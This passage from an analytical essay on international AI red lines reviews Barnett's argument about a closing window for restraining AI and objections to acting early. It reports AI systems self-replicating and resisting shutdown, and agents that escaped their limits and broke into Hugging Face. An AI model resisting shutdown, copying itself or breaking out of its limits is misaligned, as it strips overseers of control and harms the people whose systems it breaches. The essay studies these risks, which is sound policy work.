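The table somewhat supports the idea that use makes agreement harder. The campaign reports that six subjects came up independently at its workshops with officials and experts: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Mass surveillance, which governments use more than anything else in the table, is not among them. But this evidence is thin, since the campaign chose the guests and nuclear launch is also missing, perhaps because people regard it as settled.

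Some of the things the proposed red lines cover would be easier to reverse than others. The lines on uses that are already widespread, such as surveillance, concern what people do with AI, and people could mostly stop. Other lines concern what AI systems can do by themselves, such as replicating themselves or resisting shutdown. Nobody depends on those abilities now, but they would be the hardest to reverse.

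### Barnett's closing window

Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (August 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which has long campaigned for a halt to the most advanced AI development. The paper is a conceptual analysis with no experiments or survey, and its ratings are his own judgements.

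Barnett describes a possible agreement under which governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power and move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips, restrict research that could get round the limit, and inspect each other. People could keep using existing models. He then lists 15 developments that would make such an agreement harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

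| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of AI chips | Cheating on chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips, losing track of new ones | |
| Limits on training | | Training spread over many small sites, failed restrictions on research | More efficient training methods, new types of AI |
| Dangerous models | | | Developing one, releasing one, releasing one that can sustain itself |
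| Politics | Company influence, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement | Society's dependence on AI, changes in world politics | |

The limit applies to training because training is hard to hide. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers make many copies during training. Barnett therefore thinks a government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted a dangerous model.

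More efficient methods gradually weaken the limit. He cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a model takes 10,000 chips today, training an equally capable one in the same time would take about 100 chips after a little over four years at the slow rate, or after 13 or 14 months at the fast rate. Inspectors could hardly find every group of 100 chips.

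Barnett puts none of the political obstacles in the "almost impossible" column. He rates society's dependence on AI, the obstacle most like an army's dependence on drones, as difficult to reverse, and he would reduce it by letting people keep the models they have. He thinks governments could almost never undo the creation of a dangerous model. The Pentagon could cancel a laser rifle after ordering fifty prototypes, but on his account training a single dangerous model may be enough to end the chance of a ban, even if no customer ever uses it.

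His argument depends heavily on which models count as dangerous. He includes models that can substantially help to build harmful models, and models that someone could modify to do so. He assumes that no existing system meets this definition. But Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, so a stricter reader could say that some systems already do. In that case, part of the window has closed and his milder policies come too late.

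Barnett admits that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance and that governments might recognize it only after passing it. He concludes that they should act early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and exchanging information with rivals. The weakness of this argument is that it would justify urgency at any date, and people had already been warning for years that the chance to control autonomous weapons was closing. But his first steps are much less demanding than a ban, and several would be useful even if he is wrong about the danger.

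### Objections to drawing lines now

Many people think red lines should follow evidence of harm. The EU's ban on nudifiers did, and lawmakers had seen the problem, so they could describe it precisely. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the UN's AI panel treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a mysterious loss of control when a company had failed to supervise its systems. They would rather rely on corporate liability, which has a long record. The panel partly agrees, since it names neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson.

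In the report that the United Nations released in July, the panel answers that clear evidence may arrive only once governments can no longer act on it, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. This argument is more convincing for some red lines than for others. Governments can wait for evidence about chatbots that pretend to be human, because they can order companies to label them. Waiting is riskier with self-replication, since the first conclusive evidence might be a system nobody could remove. Laboratory tests are evidence too, and much of the disagreement is about how much weight they deserve.

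A second objection is that AI is a general technology, not a weapon. The panel compares it with the steam engine and electricity, and no one would have negotiated a treaty against those. This is a serious problem for Barnett's scheme, because a cap on training would hold back medicine and science along with the dangers. The objection also explains some of the suspicion Dwan describes in poorer countries. It is weaker against narrow red lines, because chemistry is a general technology too, and governments still banned chemical weapons and send inspectors to ordinary chemical plants.

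Proving compliance is harder for AI than for chemical plants, however. According to the article on the OECD's website, developers of today's language models probably cannot show that their systems will never cross a given line, so they should have to change their methods. The article compares this to nuclear power, where an operator must prove a plant is safe before starting it. Applied strictly, such a rule could keep many current products off the market, and their wide use would be a strong argument against it.

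Today's commercial use of AI largely does not create political opposition to banning abilities that nobody has built. An insurer that uses agents to process claims gains no interest in machines that copy themselves, so a ban on self-replication has few natural opponents. Commercial development may still bring self-replication closer, because developers do not build such abilities separately from useful ones. An agent that can rent computers, write code and find security flaws for its employer has most of what replication requires.

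*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, a February 2025 paper by researchers at Hugging Face, proposes not building agents that write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. Ordinary products quickly came close to this line. Coding agents now write and run code all day in many companies, and whether they stay within such limits depends on how each customer sets them up. Seventeen months after the paper was published, agents that had escaped their limits broke into Hugging Face.
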